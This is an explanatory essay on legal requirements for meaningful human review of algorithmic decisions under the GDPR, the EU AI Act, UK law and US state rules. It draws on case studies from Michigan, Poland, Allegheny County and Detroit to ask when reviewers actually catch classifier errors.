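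Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives organizations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. If a caseworker clicks to confirm each flag, the agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The claimant might then lose her right to human intervention, although national law may give her another way to appeal.

Regulators have tried to close this gap by requiring the human part to be meaningful. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from the EU's data-protection regulators that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office similarly advised in 2020 that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the policies he read, but they generally expected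 three things of reviewers:

- They have the competence and authority to override the algorithm.
- They understand how it works.
- They weigh all the relevant information and do not simply rely on its output.

The same regulators treat it as a warning sign when reviewers hardly ever disagree with an algorithm, because its decisions may then count as solely automated. But if only 5% of flags were wrong, a perfect caseworker would uphold 95% of them, so a regulator cannot interpret an agreement rate without knowing the classifier's error rate.

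The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop that change. Member states announced their agreed negotiating position on the wider package in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), dated 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once it has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until member states and Parliament agree.

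### When a score counts as the decision

Many organizations buy scores from other companies, which raises the question of who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan from the behaviour of others with similar characteristics. A lender rejected an application from a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

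The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that the GDPR uses "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. A German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the scores also affected people significantly. Therefore, if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

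The judges also worried that people would get no explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender could not explain it either, because lenders generally don't know how credit agencies calculate scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose a company supplied the benefits agency's fraud flags. Ben, the caseworker who tends to accept flags, upholds 63% of them, which is well short of "almost all". A colleague who upheld 97% without reading the files could bring the company's flags within the ruling, but so could a careful reviewer who upheld as many because the classifier was very accurate. In the second case the ruling would still help claimants, because they could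 demand from the company an explanation that the agency's reviewer could not have given them.

### What the AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build systems as well as how organizations use them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public administration. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, under which the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

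- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 26 adds that deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These rules do not set a minimum time for each case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a weak protection, since training and instructions have not reliably prevented it.

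*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly studies of whether oversight works. The benefits agency could pass a checklist by showing that its screen has an override button, but in a study it would have to show that caseworkers use the button on the right claims.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But European or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. One of the two people may be the system's operator, according to the Act's preamble,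 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Having two people check each match can remove most wrong matches, but if the system is poor enough, most of the matches left will still be wrong. Suppose each person rejects 80% of wrong matches and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of wrong matches and 81% of right ones get past both. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, about four wrong matches and three right ones remain. If the second person confirms half of the wrong matches the first one confirmed, perhaps because she knows the first person's answer, about ten wrong matches remain.

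These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review explains that the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

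### Britain and the American states

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts the regulators' earlier interpretation into law. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

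The Act also removes the general prohibition on significant automated decisions. Organizations may make them if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British claimant's protection may therefore begin only after the decision. Green warns that such rights are often weak because people must know about them and have the means to use them, and because a correction can come too late to prevent harm.

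In the United States, the rules vary by state. Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building rules for public agencies' use of AI that include a requirement for human review. Washington requires "meaningful human review" when state or local agencies use face recognition in high-impact decisions. Under more specific rules that California's privacy regulator completed in 2025, a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

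A 2026 California law deals with firing decisions that AI makes alone. As with Article 22, how well it protects workers will depend on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as the AI's. Spatola cites Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, who argue that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

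### Green's case against relying on review

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that staff must keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies assume. He cites much of the research on automation bias and explanations, but also discusses reviewers who disagree with an algorithm for bad reasons. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore introduce bias as well as remove it.

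The second flaw is that the promise of review makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that changes no sentences cannot improve sentencing and is therefore useless.

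Green finds similar reasoning in Austria, where the public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Green would keep reviewers, but he proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first have to rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is. Critics put police use of face recognition in this group. The agency would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can automate most of it, and too much human involvement might make the decision worse. If the decision needs a lot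 of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without the algorithm. In all other cases people should decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

Those experiments would start with ordinary volunteers, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, and continue with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's permission before using it.

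His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Reviewers catch some errors in nearly every experiment, and the benefits agency's reviewers would make its decisions more accurate because most of the flags are wrong. But his proposal needs only the weaker claim that an agency should have to test its reviewers because it cannot assume they will catch errors. The evidence supports that claim well. Public approval by a council vote can also make a faulty system look acceptable, especially if few voters are on benefits.

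Another reply to Green is that review can give people reasons, a way to appeal and an official responsible for the decision. This is a good argument for hearing appeals, but a much weaker one for having someone confirm every flag. A claimant who appeals can supply a letter from her employer that neither the classifier nor the first caseworker had seen, and the person hearing the appeal can explain the result to her. A caseworker who confirms a flag by clicking a button doesn't hear from the claimant or explain the decision. An agency still needs Green's process as well as appeals, because Green's process would not restore any stopped payments.

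### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system classified unemployment claims as fraudulent when it found discrepancies, such as those between a claimant's report and an employer's. In 2017, the *Detroit Free Press* reported the results of the state's review of 62,784 findings from October 2013 to August 2015.

| | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No human involvement | 40,195 | 85% |
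| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure that Crootof and colleagues give for automatic findings came from an earlier, partial review. The comparison is still between different sets of cases, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a signature.

Staff still took part in about 9,900 false accusations. Almost half of the findings they let through were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain why staff missed so many. More likely, they lacked the evidence to recognise an honest claimant, or nobody expected them to look for it. The state could demand penalties of four times the disputed benefits, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

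Michigan's experience supports Green's view that adding people does not make a bad system safe. It also shows the risk of removing them, because most of the damage occurred in cases where no person was involved.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014, Polish employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, and software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, qualified for very little help.

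Clerks met people face to face and could change their profiles, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 study by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, later listed possible reasons: clerks had little time, feared their supervisors' reaction and believed the software was objective.

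An override rate this low is suspicious, but it does not show how many profiles were wrong. No later event could prove that somebody had belonged in a different profile, so there was no obvious reference label to compare the profiles with. Clerks could also have influenced the outcome by how they recorded an answer, which would not count as an override.

The system ended because of a court ruling rather than anything its clerks did. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on profiling had to be set out in a statute, and the government abolished the system the following year. This fits Green's argument that the more important check is on whether an agency should use an algorithm at all.

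### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that public employees can resist a wrong score. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used administrative records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, it also labels the investigation "mandatory". A worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

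After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the score's inputs, often recording a zero where the true value was higher. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

| Reports | Share investigated |
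|---|---|
| All labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

Workers were clearly better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a report should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low. But they investigated 57% of the families that the tool had mistakenly labelled, and outside the highest score range, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as those with correct scores.

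The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among the families investigated in the 11–15 range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the others. The workers also took the tool into account. After its launch, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the information workers had. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the correct data still appeared. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so new staff might not do as well. These explanations come from discussions with the county, because the researchers could not vary the conditions.

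The study is also limited because its "correct" score is the one the tool would have produced without the fault, not the truth about the child. It shows that workers could detect bad data when they had good data in front of them, but not that they would notice if the tool misjudged a family whose records were accurate, which is the more usual kind of classifier error.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

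In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face-recognition software had matched a still from the shop's surveillance video with an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Green calls this the first known arrest in the United States to result from a faulty match.

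Two people checked the match before Williams was arrested. A detective received it as a lead and could have looked for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day. The contractor could have said that Williams was not the man in the video. But face-recognition software searches for similar faces, so its wrong matches tend to be lookalikes. A person who compares a lookalike with the same video mostly repeats the software's test, so their agreement adds little evidence.

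The same sequence led to another wrongful arrest in 2023, when Detroit police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The software had suggested an old photograph of her, and the victim then chose it from a lineup. Green cites a study of live face recognition in London in which police also trusted matches too much, judging them correct three times as often as they were.

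Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that police would need independent evidence to arrest someone, not just a match or a match followed directly by a photo lineup. This is a better safeguard than requiring two people to confirm the match, because two people had effectively done that in Williams's case.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than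 on the design of the systems they were using.

Green argues that oversight policies encourage this. After Williams's arrest, all three companies whose technology the police had used blamed how people had handled the match. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The department had also chosen technology known to be less accurate on Black faces for a city where most residents are Black.

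The detective does not fit Elish's description perfectly, because he could have investigated further, and Green accepts that he should have. The description better fits a Polish clerk who had little time for each person and expected trouble from a supervisor. It would also fit a caseworker who gets twenty seconds to review each flag. If a claimant sued, the agency could produce the caseworker's signature as proof of human review.

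A legal duty to name a competent overseer can make this problem worse if nobody examines the overseer's working conditions. The SCHUFA judgment has the opposite effect because it places legal duties on the company that calculates the score.

### The conditions that made a difference

Comparing these four systems suggests which conditions matter, but it cannot prove why review worked in one and failed in another, because the systems operated in different places and made different kinds of predictions.

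Reviewers need information that does not come from the classifier. Hotline workers in Allegheny had the call and the family's records, whereas the contractor in Detroit had only the video that produced the match. But information is not enough by itself. Polish clerks could question unemployed people directly and still changed almost no profiles.

Reviewers also need time to use that information. Neither Article 14 nor the British definition of meaningful involvement specifies how much. An agency can time a proper check and compare the result with the hours its staff have available.

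Reviewers' authority depends less on the written rules than on what happens to people who use it. The Polish rules let clerks change a profile, but the clerks reportedly feared their supervisors' reaction. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, yet about a third of the reports with that label were not investigated. Requiring approval may therefore not be a serious obstacle when supervisors are willing to give it.

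Finally, someone has to know how often the classifier is wrong. Michigan established its error rates only after it had accused tens of thousands of people. Knowing the error rate is useful only if it can lead an agency to stop using the system, and Detroit kept using face recognition even though its police chief put the error rate at 96%. Green's proposal would require an agency to produce this evidence before it starts using a system, when the system is still easy to reject.
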